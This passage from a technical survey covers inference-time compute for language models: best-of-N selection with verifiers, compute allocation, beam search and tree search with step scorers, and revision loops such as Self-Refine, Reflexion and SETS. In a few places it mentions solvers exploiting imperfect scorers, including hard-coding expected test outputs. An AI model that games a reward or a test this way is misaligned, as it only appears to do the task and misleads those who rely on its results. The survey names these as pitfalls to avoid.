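Newer models have the same gap between coverage and selection. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled five attempts per task from GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks. A single attempt succeeded 83.1 per cent of the time, and at least one of the five succeeded on 92.1 per cent of tasks. Using a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier to select one of the five raised the success rate to 86.5 per cent. On SWE-bench Verified, they selected from three attempts, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. This achieved a success rate of 78.2 per cent, only 1.4 points higher than Opus 4.5 alone.

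Kwok and colleagues compare attempts in pairs, using a scoring method that avoids most ties. A prompted judge normally reports its most likely score, and on Terminal-Bench such a judge gave both attempts the same score in 26.7 per cent of comparisons. Kwok and colleagues instead average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. For example, an attempt with a 60 per cent chance of a 5 and a 40 per cent chance of a 4 gets 4.6, while one with chances of 90 and 10 per cent gets 4.9, although the most likely score for both is 5. They repeat each comparison eight times on each of three criteria, for 24 scorings per pair. Comparing all pairs of 20 attempts would take 190 comparisons, but comparing each attempt mainly with the three leaders from a first round takes 74.

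*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a useful measure of selection, the share of the possible gain that it recovers:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{accuracy after selection}-\text{pass@1}}{\text{coverage}-\text{pass@1}}$$

| Solver and test | Samples | Pass@1 | Coverage | After selection | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH, best of three rules | 10,000 | 27% | 98.4% | 41.4% | 20% |
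| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500, majority vote | 256 | 27% | 88% | 45% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5, Terminal-Bench V2, prompted verifier | 5 | 83.1% | 92.1% | 86.5% | 38% |
| Three models, SWE-bench Verified, prompted verifier | 3 | 76.1% | 84.4% | 78.2% | 25% |

The shares don't rank the methods, because coverage keeps rising with more samples, which makes the same selection rule look worse. *ScaleDiag* (2026) studied four models that locate items on a computer screen and found that selection recovered almost none of the possible gain. A perfect choice among eight samples would have added 5.1 to 11.0 points of accuracy. Choosing the point closest to the other samples, which is roughly like voting, changed accuracy by −1.4 to +0.3 points.

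An exception is *SWE-Master* (2026), where selection on software issues closely tracked coverage. Its verifier is a model that reads the test cases and predicts the outcome of running them on each proposed fix. It therefore has much more information than a judge that sees only the issue and the fix.

To choose $N$, a developer can draw one large pool of samples for each of a few hundred labelled problems, then apply the selection rule to random subsets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to see where accuracy stops improving. For majority vote on mathematics, this has usually happened between 64 and 128 samples, though most of the gain comes much earlier. With an exact verifier, only the budget limits $N$, but with an imperfect one, a larger $N$ can eventually make the result worse.

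### More answers or more checking

Checks use up compute that could have paid for more samples, and many comparisons leave this out. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared majority vote with best-of-N using generative verifiers. If each check takes $\lambda$ times as many tokens as a solution, $S$ solutions with $V$ checks each cost

$$C=S(1+\lambda V)$$

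in units of one solution, assuming that the same size of model does both jobs. Their trained verifiers had $\lambda=2$, so a solution with 32 checks cost 65 units. Four such solutions cost as much as a vote among 260.

At equal numbers of solutions, the verifier looked better, since it matched the vote with a quarter as many. At equal compute, the vote won until the budget was large:

| Solver and test | Verifier | Compute to match the vote | Compute for the larger gain | Gain over the vote's best |
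|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | Trained | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | Trained | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | Prompted | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | Prompted | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

QwQ-32B is a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, so the pattern isn't limited to older kinds of solver. Checking helped more on hard problems. On the hardest level of MATH, the trained verifier gave a relative improvement of up to 30 per cent over the vote, and on AIME 2024 it almost doubled the vote's accuracy, using 256 times the compute. The trained verifier also matched the accuracy of a prompted one with as little as a sixteenth of the compute.

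When a developer uses a verifier, the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks per solution as the compute budget $C$ increases. Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of checks per solution as $C^{0.39}$. With ten times the budget, the best allocation has about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

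When the verifier writes long critiques, it makes sense to add votes until accuracy levels off, then use any remaining compute to check answers to the harder problems. A scorer that reads a solution and outputs a number needs far less compute per answer, and a test suite may need almost none, so either can be worth using from the start.

### Stopping early

A fixed $N$ wastes samples on easy problems. If the check is exact and takes little compute, the solver can produce one answer at a time and stop at the first that passes. At $p=0.2$ with a limit of 16, this takes 4.9 samples on average and succeeds exactly as often as drawing all 16.

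Sampling can stop once the leading answer is a set number of votes ahead, which requires no verifier. If a verifier scores each answer, sampling can instead stop at the first answer above a chosen score, possibly after one sample. Korman compared the two rules on the same GSM8K problems. At about two samples per problem, the score rule was right 74.7 per cent of the time and the vote rule 69.4 per cent. At about eight samples, the difference was less than one percentage point.

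The decision is harder when a cheap scorer is available but the reliable check is expensive, such as a long test run. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, work out when an answer deserves the expensive check. Let $c_s$ be the cost of producing and scoring an answer, $c_v$ the cost of checking it, and $h(r)$ the chance that an answer with score $r$ passes. The cheapest policy checks an answer only if $h(r)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which solves

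$$c_v\,\mathbb E\big[\max\{h(R)-\tau,0\}\big]=\tau c_s$$

where $R$ is the score of a random answer. The expected total cost is then $c_v/\tau$. Suppose an answer costs 1 and a check costs 10. One answer in ten gets a high score and has a 50 per cent chance of passing, and the rest have a 2 per cent chance. The equation becomes $10\times0.1\times(0.5-\tau)=\tau$, so $\tau=0.25$. Checking only the high-scoring answers costs 40 on average, while checking every answer costs about 162. If a check cost only 0.1, the threshold would fall below 0.02 and it would be cheapest to check everything.

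In practice nobody knows $h$ for a new problem. The paper's algorithm, ADAP, needs only the assumption that higher-scoring answers are at least as likely to pass. It works in rounds:

1. Draw a small batch of answers, score them and add them to a pool of unchecked answers.
2. Rank the pool by score and check the highest-ranked answers, up to the limit for this round.
3. Stop if one passes. Otherwise, remove the failed answers, roughly double the budget and start another round.

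Dughmi and colleagues prove that ADAP's expected cost is at most 154 times that of the best policy with full knowledge of the problem. That bound is too loose to help with budgeting, but in their experiments ADAP outperformed policies that use fixed numbers of answers and checks. They set the cost of a check at ten times that of an answer. ADAP always succeeded, while the best fixed policy with the same average cost succeeded in 74.4 per cent of trials on problems from the HMMT mathematics contest and 88 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. A fixed policy that always succeeded cost 2.9 times as much as ADAP on HMMT and 5.5 times as much on LiveCodeBench.

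ADAP's perfect record comes partly from the choice of problems. The experiments excluded every problem whose sample pool contained no right answer, including 33 of the 60 from HMMT. ADAP would keep doubling its budget on such a problem, so a real system needs a limit on that budget. The final check must also be reliable, since each wrong answer it examines adds another chance of a false acceptance.

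### Predicting the gain from a small labelled set

A team comparing many solvers may want to know which will benefit from best-of-N before scoring all their samples. *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics* (Zhang and Li, 2027) tests whether the samples contain enough information to predict this. Zhang and Li drew 64 answers to each of 200 labelled problems at three temperatures, for 56 combinations of model, training method and task. The models had 2 to 9 billion parameters.

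Their predictor is a linear regression on four statistics: how much the share of the most common answer varies between problems, how scattered the answers are on a typical problem, how much answer length varies, and how early the first right answer appears. On combinations left out of the fitting, the predicted order of gains had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the measured order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For pass@1 alone, the correlation was between −0.24 and +0.12, depending on which combinations they held out together. The coverage examples would suggest this, since two solvers with the same average can differ greatly in how many problems they can solve at least once.

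The full predictor may be more complex than necessary. On 50 of the combinations, the average scatter of a solver's answers alone had a correlation of 0.889 with the gains, compared with 0.890 for the full predictor. The predictions of an earlier version with 18 statistics had no correlation with the gains from majority vote. When Zhang and Li fitted that version without any programming tasks, its predictions had a correlation of −0.56 with the gains on those tasks. They had measured agreement between programs by comparing function names and arguments, which can match even when the programs behave differently.

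Fitting the predictor required measuring the gain for about 19 combinations, and scoring each one took roughly 30 minutes of GPU time. The predictor therefore saves time overall only after it has replaced scoring for about 19 more. A team comparing two or three solvers should measure the gain directly, using the same labelled samples that it needs for choosing $N$.

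## Searching step by step with scores for partial solutions

In best-of-N sampling, the solver writes every answer to the end, even if the first line is wrong. Step-by-step search scores unfinished solutions, drops the low-scoring ones and continues the rest. Whether this beats best-of-N depends mostly on how well the scorer can judge a solution from its opening steps.

### What a score on an unfinished solution estimates

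Let $s$ be the problem together with the steps written so far, and $a$ a possible next step. The most useful score for a search is the chance that the solver $\pi$ reaches the right answer if it takes that step and then finishes the solution:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=P(\text{right final answer}\mid s,\ a,\ \pi\text{ writes the rest})$$

Math-Shepherd's sampled labels approximate this value, while human labels mark whether the step is correct. Developers use scorers trained on either kind of label in the same search procedures.

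Early pruning can save compute. Suppose solutions have ten steps and 20 per cent of first steps are correct. A correct first step leads to a correct answer half the time, and a wrong one never does. Sampling 16 full solutions takes 160 steps and produces at least one correct answer 81 per cent of the time. A search could instead sample 16 first steps, pick a correct one if there is one, and have the solver complete it four times. That takes 52 steps and produces at least one correct answer 91 per cent of the time.

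This assumes a perfect scorer. If the scores were pure noise, the same search would commit to a wrong first step four times out of five and succeed 19 per cent of the time. Generating five full solutions, at 50 steps, would succeed 41 per cent of the time.

### Beam search and lookahead search

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions and extends them together. A line break usually marks the end of a step. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, use this version:

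1. Sample $N$ first steps.
2. Score each partial solution.
3. Keep the $N/M$ with the highest scores.
4. Sample $M$ next steps for each one kept, which brings the total back to $N$, and return to step 2.

The search ends when the solutions are finished or after 40 rounds, and a verifier-weighted vote chooses among the final answers. With $N=16$ and $M=4$, the search keeps four partial solutions each round. The solver generates about as much text as it would for 16 full samples, so $N$ is a fair measure of its work under both methods, although the scorer runs more often in the search.

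Snell and colleagues call $M$ the beam width, but many other papers use that term for the number of partial solutions kept. Beam search becomes best-of-N if it generates only one continuation per partial solution, and greedy search if it keeps only one partial solution each round, as *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) points out.

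Lookahead search aims to make the scores more accurate. Before judging a candidate step, the solver writes up to $k$ further steps at a temperature of 0. The scorer rates the result, and that rating becomes the candidate's score. Snell and colleagues count the compute used as $N(k+1)$ samples, so looking three steps ahead with $N=16$ counts as 64 full solutions.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search can't return to a branch it has dropped. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps every branch and decides repeatedly where to spend the next attempt. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, describe four phases:

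1. Select: start at the problem and follow promising steps down to the edge of the tree.
2. Expand: sample new steps from there.
3. Roll out: let the solver finish the solution.
4. Backpropagate: score the finished solution and update the averages and visit counts of all the steps leading to it.

The standard selection rule is the upper confidence bound for trees, which *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) traces to Kocsis and Szepesvári's work in 2006. It chooses the step with the highest value of

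$$U_a=\frac{W_a}{n_a}+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_a}}$$

Here $W_a$ is the total score of the solutions that went through step $a$, $n_a$ is the number of those solutions, and $n$ is the number of visits to the point where the steps branch. The first term is the average score. The second is a bonus for steps with few visits, scaled by the constant $c$.

Suppose $c=0.5$ and the search has tried three first steps, A, B and C, once each. Their finished solutions scored 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. All three have the same bonus, so the search chooses A and adds a second step. The new finished solution scores 0.2, which lowers A's average to 0.5 and makes B the next choice. Two attempts through B then score 0.9 and 0.7.

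| Attempts so far | A: average, $U$ | B: average, $U$ | C: average, $U$ | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80, 1.32 | 0.60, 1.12 | 0.10, 0.62 | A |
| 4 | 0.50, 0.92 | 0.60, 1.19 | 0.10, 0.69 | B |
| 5 | 0.50, 0.95 | 0.75, 1.20 | 0.10, 0.73 | B |
| 6 | 0.50, 0.97 | 0.73, 1.12 | 0.10, 0.77 | B |

A greedy search would have stayed with A after the first three scores. C's bonus keeps growing while the search explores other options, so the search will eventually try C again.

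Tree searches modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, also use a learned value model to judge partial solutions. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* changes how such a search divides its budget by using Sequential Halving, which gives several candidates equal attempts, drops the worse half and repeats. With this and a different way of sampling candidates, accuracy on GSM8K kept improving as the token budget grew.

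### Search against best-of-N

Most later work starts from a comparison by Snell and colleagues. They used PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, on 500 MATH test problems, with budgets of up to 256 samples. Beam search did much better than best-of-N at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up behind. Lookahead search generally did worst for the same compute. Snell and colleagues argue that lookahead search stands in for MCTS when the scorer is fixed, but they didn't test MCTS itself.

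This is probably because a stronger search finds more of the scorer's mistakes. Some solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. Random errors alone can cause the selected candidate to be overrated. If all candidates are equally good and the scores have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-scoring of four is overrated by about 0.10 on average and the highest-scoring of sixteen by about 0.18. Beam search selects this way at every step. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) studies this overestimation.

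Snell and colleagues also sorted the problems into five equal-sized difficulty levels by the solver's pass@1, estimated from 2,048 samples per problem. On levels 1 and 2, the easiest, beam search got worse as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On levels 3 and 4, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. No method made much progress on level 5. When a solver usually succeeds, guidance can add little and may still lead it to a wrong answer. Guidance is more useful when the solver rarely finds a good approach but the scorer can recognize one.

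### Revising in sequence or sampling in parallel

The same study compared fresh attempts with revisions, in which the solver reads its earlier answers before writing another. To train a revision model, the team sampled 64 answers per problem and placed up to four wrong answers before a right one, preferring wrong answers with similar wording. They then fine-tuned the solver on these sequences.

The revision model's pass@1 rose gradually along a chain of revisions, even beyond the four it had seen in training. But the model also turned about 38 per cent of right answers into wrong ones, so the system needed a scorer or a vote to choose from the whole chain. With this selection, generating answers in sequence did slightly better than generating the same number in parallel. Easy problems did best when the whole budget went to revisions, while harder ones did best with a mixture of revisions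 and fresh attempts, presumably because revision improves an existing approach and a fresh attempt can find a different one.

In the study, choosing the best method for each difficulty level reduced the compute needed fourfold. In search, 16 samples nearly matched best-of-N with 64, and in revision, 64 samples outperformed 256 parallel ones. The gains were similar when the team estimated difficulty from the scorer's average rating instead of the known answers, though in search the benefit was somewhat smaller at large budgets.

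However, the fourfold figure leaves out the cost of estimating difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem, eight times the largest search budget. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, offer a cheaper approach, though they tested it with majority vote and not with search. For each training question $x$, they measure accuracy with $b=1$, 2, 4, 8 and 16 samples and find the number that maximizes

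$$\text{Acc}(x,b)-\lambda b$$

where $\lambda$ is a price per sample, set to meet the average budget. If $\lambda=0.05$, raising accuracy from 0.5 with one sample to 0.7 with four is worth the cost, but raising it from 0.95 to 0.97 is not. A small classifier then learns to predict the best number from 16 features, such as the question's length and the uncertainty in a single quick answer. On MATH problems with DeepSeek-V3, this was right 56.2 per cent of the time using 1.87 samples on average, compared with 51.7 per cent for two samples on every question. The benchmark had only 200 questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

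### More inference or a larger model

Snell and colleagues also asked whether the extra compute would be better spent on a larger model. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token, and generating text takes about two. If a model $M$ times larger trains on the same data and generates the same amount of text, the smaller model can match its total compute by multiplying its own inference compute by

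$$M+3\,\frac{D_{\text{pretrain}}}{D_{\text{inference}}}\,(M-1)$$

where the $D$s are the numbers of tokens in pretraining and in all later use. For $M=14$, a lightly used model that generates 0.16 times as many tokens as it trained on can spend about 258 times as much on each answer. At 0.79 times, the multiple is 63, and at 22 times it is only 16.

PaLM 2-S* with extra inference compute generally beat a model about 14 times larger that gave one greedy answer when questions were easy and use was light. The larger model won on hard questions and under heavy use. A service with millions of users probably counts as heavy use.

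These results required fine-tuning both the scorer and the revision model. The team first tried a scorer trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels, but even best-of-N could exploit it, probably because those labels covered another model's solutions. They then trained a scorer on completions from their own solver. They fine-tuned the revision model because prompting alone was largely ineffective. The search experiments count as training-free because they left the solver unchanged, but the revision experiments changed its weights, so they provide little evidence about what prompting an unmodified model could achieve.

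### Small solvers and borrowed scorers

Most teams will use a scorer trained by others for a different solver. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* with solvers of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and seven openly available step scorers. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, search improved markedly with more compute under some scorers, but under Math-Shepherd and two others it did worse than a majority vote. One of these scorers gave high ratings to short, wrong answers. Search is more vulnerable to such a bias than best-of-N because it uses the scorer to choose each step of the solution.

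The best method also depended on the size of the solver:

| Solver size | Easy problems | Medium problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7 billion | Best-of-N | Beam search | Beam search |
| 7 to 32 billion | Separate beam searches | Separate beam searches | Beam search |
| 72 billion | Best-of-N | Best-of-N | Best-of-N |

"Separate beam searches" means splitting the budget among several independent searches to keep the solutions varied. Liu and colleagues call a problem easy if the solver's pass@1 is above 50 per cent and hard if it is below 10 per cent. Sorting problems into equal-sized difficulty groups, as Snell and colleagues do, would be misleading for a strong solver, because the 72-billion-parameter model had a pass@1 above 80 per cent on 76 per cent of the problems.

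With the best method for each case, a 1-billion-parameter model outperformed a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH500, and a 7-billion-parameter model outperformed OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The larger models had only one attempt per problem, and the 7-billion-parameter model had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Search can therefore make a small solver competitive on contest mathematics, but these results don't show that it can replace training a strong one.

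### Scoring progress

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that a search should not rank steps by the usual score, $Q^{\pi}$, which is the chance of success after the step. Suppose a beam has room for two partial solutions. One has a 0.55 chance of success and continuations at 0.60 and 0.50. The other has a 0.20 chance and a continuation at 0.40. Ranking by $Q^{\pi}$ keeps both continuations of the first, including the one that lowered the chance of success, and drops the step that doubled it.

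They therefore add a term for progress, the change in the chance of success that a step brings about. They measure it for a second solver $\mu$, called the prover, and rank steps by

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

where $A^{\mu}$ is the change in the prover's chance and $\alpha$ is a weight. The prover needs to be of middling strength. A very weak one fails from everywhere and a very strong one succeeds from everywhere, so neither registers much progress.

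One convenient prover is the original solver with best-of-$K$ sampling. If a step raises the solver's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2, it raises the chance of at least one success in four attempts from 0.34 to 0.59, a clear signal. With 32 attempts, the chance rises only from 0.97 to nearly 1, which leaves almost no signal. $K=4$ also worked best in the experiments. The largest solver, with 27 billion parameters, did better with a 9-billion-parameter prover than with itself as the prover.

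On MATH, beam search with these scores was more than 8 per cent more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome scorer. It used 1.5 to 5 times less compute according to the abstract, but 10 times less for the two smaller solvers and 5 times less for the largest according to the results section. Beam search that ranked steps by $Q^{\pi}$ alone needed eight times the compute.

Setlur and colleagues used the same kind of score as a reward in reinforcement learning. Solvers with 2 and 9 billion parameters reached a final accuracy more than 7 per cent higher than with outcome rewards alone, and they needed about a sixth as much data to reach the same accuracy. A step that makes progress earns credit even if the solution later fails, so the solver keeps exploring promising partial solutions.

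### Waiting time and cheap checks

The number of samples or operations can be a poor measure of how long a user waits. Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?*, measured waiting time and cost per token for reasoning models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy levelled off as the models took more time. Spreading the 14-billion-parameter model over four processors made it only about 1.7 times as fast, and the smallest model became slower. They tested long single solutions, not step-by-step search. The problem is probably worse for beam search, because each round must wait for the slowest candidate and then for the scorer, whereas best-of-N can run all its samples in parallel.

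A cheap program can reduce the scorer's share of this work. Zi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic PRM*, have the solver write each step in a fixed format that names an operation and its inputs. The search then works as follows:

1. Sample four next steps for each partial solution.
2. Run each operation and discard the step if its arithmetic, data types or physical units are wrong.
3. Score the remaining steps with a 7-billion-parameter model.
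4. Keep the partial solutions with the highest total scores.

The scorer is still necessary because a calculation can be correct but irrelevant, for example if a step uses the initial velocity where it should use the final one. Zi and colleagues trained the scorer on such errors, which the program can't catch. They count about 0.05 billion operations for each check by the program and 14.5 billion for each score.

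| Search | Partial solutions kept | Billions of operations for checks and scores | Relative time | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scorer | 8 | 450 | 1.00 | 81.0% |
| Checks first | 8 | 324 | 0.78 | 82.6% |
| Checks first | 11 | 446 | 1.04 | 83.8% |
| Standard scorer | 16 | 900 | 1.95 | 82.3% |
| Checks first | 22 | 891 | 2.05 | 85.6% |

The two scorers were trained differently, which may explain some of the higher accuracy, so the evidence that the checks helped is stronger for the saved compute. The approach also requires someone to maintain a library of operations, and it saves less compute in areas such as geometry.

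### Why DeepSeek gave up on search

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains why DeepSeek abandoned step scoring and MCTS while developing its reasoning model. The researchers argued that steps are hard to define in general reasoning and hard to check without costly human labels. They also objected that a solver trained against a step scorer learns to exploit it, and that retraining the scorer complicates the process. They found step scorers useful for ranking answers and guiding searches, but not worth the extra compute in large-scale reinforcement learning.

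DeepSeek's researchers tried Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) in the hope of repeating the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. A value model guided the search, and they used the answers it found to train both the solver and the value model for another round. But text offers far more possible continuations than a board game. Limiting the branches at each point left the search stuck in poor regions, and the researchers couldn't train a value model accurate enough to keep improving the solver. "DeepSeek-R1" concludes that MCTS can help at inference with a value model trained beforehand, and cautions that the failures with MCTS and process reward models don't prove that either method is unworkable.

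Later evidence mostly supports them for trained scorers. Cinquin and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on 23 sets of mathematics problems with a step scorer from the same model family. Best-of-8 was right 72.7 per cent of the time, beam search 71.9 per cent and MCTS 71.2 per cent, although both searches generated considerably more tokens. Best-first search, which always extends the partial solution with the highest score, was right only 46.0 per cent of the time. The solver could solve more problems than any of these methods did, since at least one of eight samples was right on 79.8 per cent of problems.

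The scores were less reliable at earlier steps, where a search needs them most. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. MCTS probably held up because this version used only the scores of finished solutions. The study covers one solver and one scorer, but the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) also reports that tree search's success often depends on the scorer's accuracy.

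Better scorers improve search. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a new way of training the scorer raised beam-search accuracy by 4.9 per cent over an outcome-trained scorer on both MATH500 and Gaokao, a set of Chinese exam problems. The experiment did not test whether best-of-N would have done as well.

The case against using search in training is less settled. Setlur and colleagues found gains from step rewards, contrary to DeepSeek's experience, but they used much smaller solvers and tested only on mathematics. *DeepSearch* (2025) reintroduces MCTS into RLVR. Tree search also has a much firmer basis in formal mathematics, where Lean can reject an invalid step exactly, as in Google DeepMind's AlphaProof.

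## Revising answers and keeping lessons in text

Selection and search use a verdict to choose among texts that the solver writes without seeing it. A revision loop puts the verdict into the prompt so that the solver can respond to it:

1. The solver writes an answer.
2. A verifier checks it.
3. A script or a model turns the result into written feedback.
4. The solver reads the problem, its earlier answer and the feedback, and writes a new answer. The loop then returns to step 2 until an answer passes or the rounds run out.

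Failed tests, compiler errors and Lean's error messages come from outside the model and give it information it didn't have. A model's critique of its own answer comes from the same weights as the answer, so it may repeat the same mistakes. A trained critic falls between the two. Wei and colleagues describe LM2, which splits a problem into sub-questions and checks the answers with a verifier trained to recognize nine types of error.

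### A program repaired in two rounds

The faulty program from the start should add the odd numbers in even positions, counting from zero. Suppose a script runs it on two tests and reports the results to the solver after each attempt:

| Attempt | Core of the program | [5, 8, 7, 1], expected 12 | [3, 3, 3, 3, 3], expected 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | `sum(x for x in a if x % 2 == 1)` | 13 | 15 |
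| First revision | `sum(x for x in a[1::2] if x % 2 == 1)` | 1 | 6 |
| Second revision | `sum(x for x in a[::2] if x % 2 == 1)` | 12 | 9 |

The first draft ignores positions. After reading the results, the solver revises it to take every second element, but starts from the second one, as if positions were numbered from one. The function now returns 1 for the first list, which is a useful clue because 1 is the list's last element and should be skipped. The second revision starts from the first element and passes.

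The script should rerun every test in each round, since a repair can break a case that worked before. The developer should also hold some tests back, because a solver that is given the expected outputs could write a program that just returns them. Without any tests, the solver would have to find the mistake by rereading its draft, and it might miss it.

### What a revision can gain and lose

Suppose a solver's accuracy is $A$, and a round of revision corrects a share $f$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $g$ of its right ones. The new accuracy is

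$$A' = A(1-g)+(1-A)f$$

If revision corrects a fraction $f=0.3$ of wrong answers and spoils a fraction $g=0.02$ of right ones, it raises an accuracy of 50 per cent to 64 per cent but lowers an accuracy of 95 per cent to 94.6 per cent. Accuracy falls in the second case because a strong solver has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil. An exact check prevents revision from spoiling right answers, because the loop stops as soon as the answer is right.

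### Self-Refine and Reflexion

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used one model to write an answer, then give feedback and revise for up to four rounds. Each revision prompt contained all the earlier drafts and their feedback. Specific feedback, such as advice to replace a slow loop with the formula $n(n+1)/2$, worked best. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 per cent with specific feedback, 31.2 per cent with generic feedback and 0 with none.

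The method worked well for style but badly for mathematics. GPT-4's score for writing dialogue rose from 25.4 to 74.6 per cent, but its mathematics score rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 per cent. ChatGPT responded to 94 per cent of the mathematics answers by saying that everything looked good. The gain in mathematics exceeded five points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

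In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had an agent write a short lesson after each failed attempt and read it before the next. The agent kept at most three lessons to fit the model's prompt limit. In AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials, while an agent that only retried stopped improving after six or seven trials. On the HumanEval coding problems, where the model wrote its own tests, it solved 91 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for GPT-4 alone.

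On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, writing a lesson added 8 points over just showing the agent its previous attempt. But a script checked each answer against the correct one between trials, and a deployed system would not have the correct answer.

### The objection to self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, identified this flaw in Reflexion and another early method. They repeated the experiments in two ways, first stopping at the correct answer and then letting the model decide whether to change its answer:

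| Model and test | One answer | Up to two rounds, stopping at the correct answer | Two rounds, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Stopping revision once an answer is correct prevents right answers from being changed. On multiple-choice questions, it also means that each further round rules out the previous answer. CommonSenseQA offers five choices, so guessing at random among the remaining four would correct half the wrong answers within two rounds. That alone would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8 to 87.9 per cent, close to the 89.7 per cent in the table.

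Some earlier comparisons were unfair in other ways. In one method, several copies of a model criticize each other's answers. With nine responses each, this method answered 83.0 per cent of GSM8K problems correctly, while a majority vote answered 88.2 per cent correctly. Self-Refine's test of writing sentences with required words used a weak initial prompt. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirements clearly in that prompt, a single answer scored 81.8 per cent, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1 per cent.

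A fair test of revision therefore withholds the correct answers, allows the baseline as many model calls and gives it equally clear instructions.

### Revision combined with voting

Newer models are better at checking their own work, though not on every task. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *SETS*, sampled several answers, had the model check and correct each one for a few rounds, and took a majority vote of the results. They compared this with a plain vote and with Self-Refine, using Gemini 1.5 Pro. The figures in brackets are average output tokens per problem:

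| Test | Vote of 100 answers | Self-Refine, one answer | SETS, 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | 49.9% (35,200) | 59.5% (4,200) | 68.5% (48,400) |
| MATH500 | 87.8% (47,000) | 87.8% (1,400) | 89.3% (25,400) |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 32.2% (82,900) | 23.3% (5,200) | 33.3% (81,400) |
| Predicting a program's output | 54.3% (16,500) | 74.9% (1,100) | 77.8% (20,600) |

On trip planning, revising a single answer beat voting over 100 answers and used about an eighth of the tokens. On AIME, revising a single answer did much worse than voting, and SETS beat voting by only about a point.

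In predicting program outputs, SETS outperformed always choosing the best ordinary sample, so revision reached answers that sampling had missed. However, the original samples averaged only about 165 tokens, and the correction prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Some of the gain may come from this clearer prompt, an objection Huang and colleagues raised to the earlier work.

The results depended on how well each model could find its own errors. Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 94 per cent of its wrong trip plans, and 98 per cent of the plans it rejected were wrong. On MATH500, by contrast, only 15 per cent of the answers Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected were wrong, and one round of correction lowered its accuracy from 94.8 to 91.0 per cent. Rejections are bound to be less reliable when wrong answers are rare, just as passes are when right answers are rare.

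Revision also didn't make up for weaker reasoning. With a budget of a million output tokens per problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite solved 64.6 per cent of the trip-planning problems using SETS with its reasoning mode off. With the mode on, it solved 80.0 per cent using a vote and 81.1 per cent using SETS.

### The olympiad pipeline

Voting works no better for proofs than for programs. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, relied on repeated checking instead. One model plays every part:

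1. The solver writes a proof.
2. It reviews and improves the proof. This gives it a second reasoning budget, since Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up its 32,768 tokens on the first draft.
3. The model, now prompted as a strict grader, lists critical errors and gaps in the justification. The prompt forbids it to fix them.
4. Optionally, the model reviews this list and removes mistaken complaints.
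5. The solver revises the proof, and the process returns to step 3.

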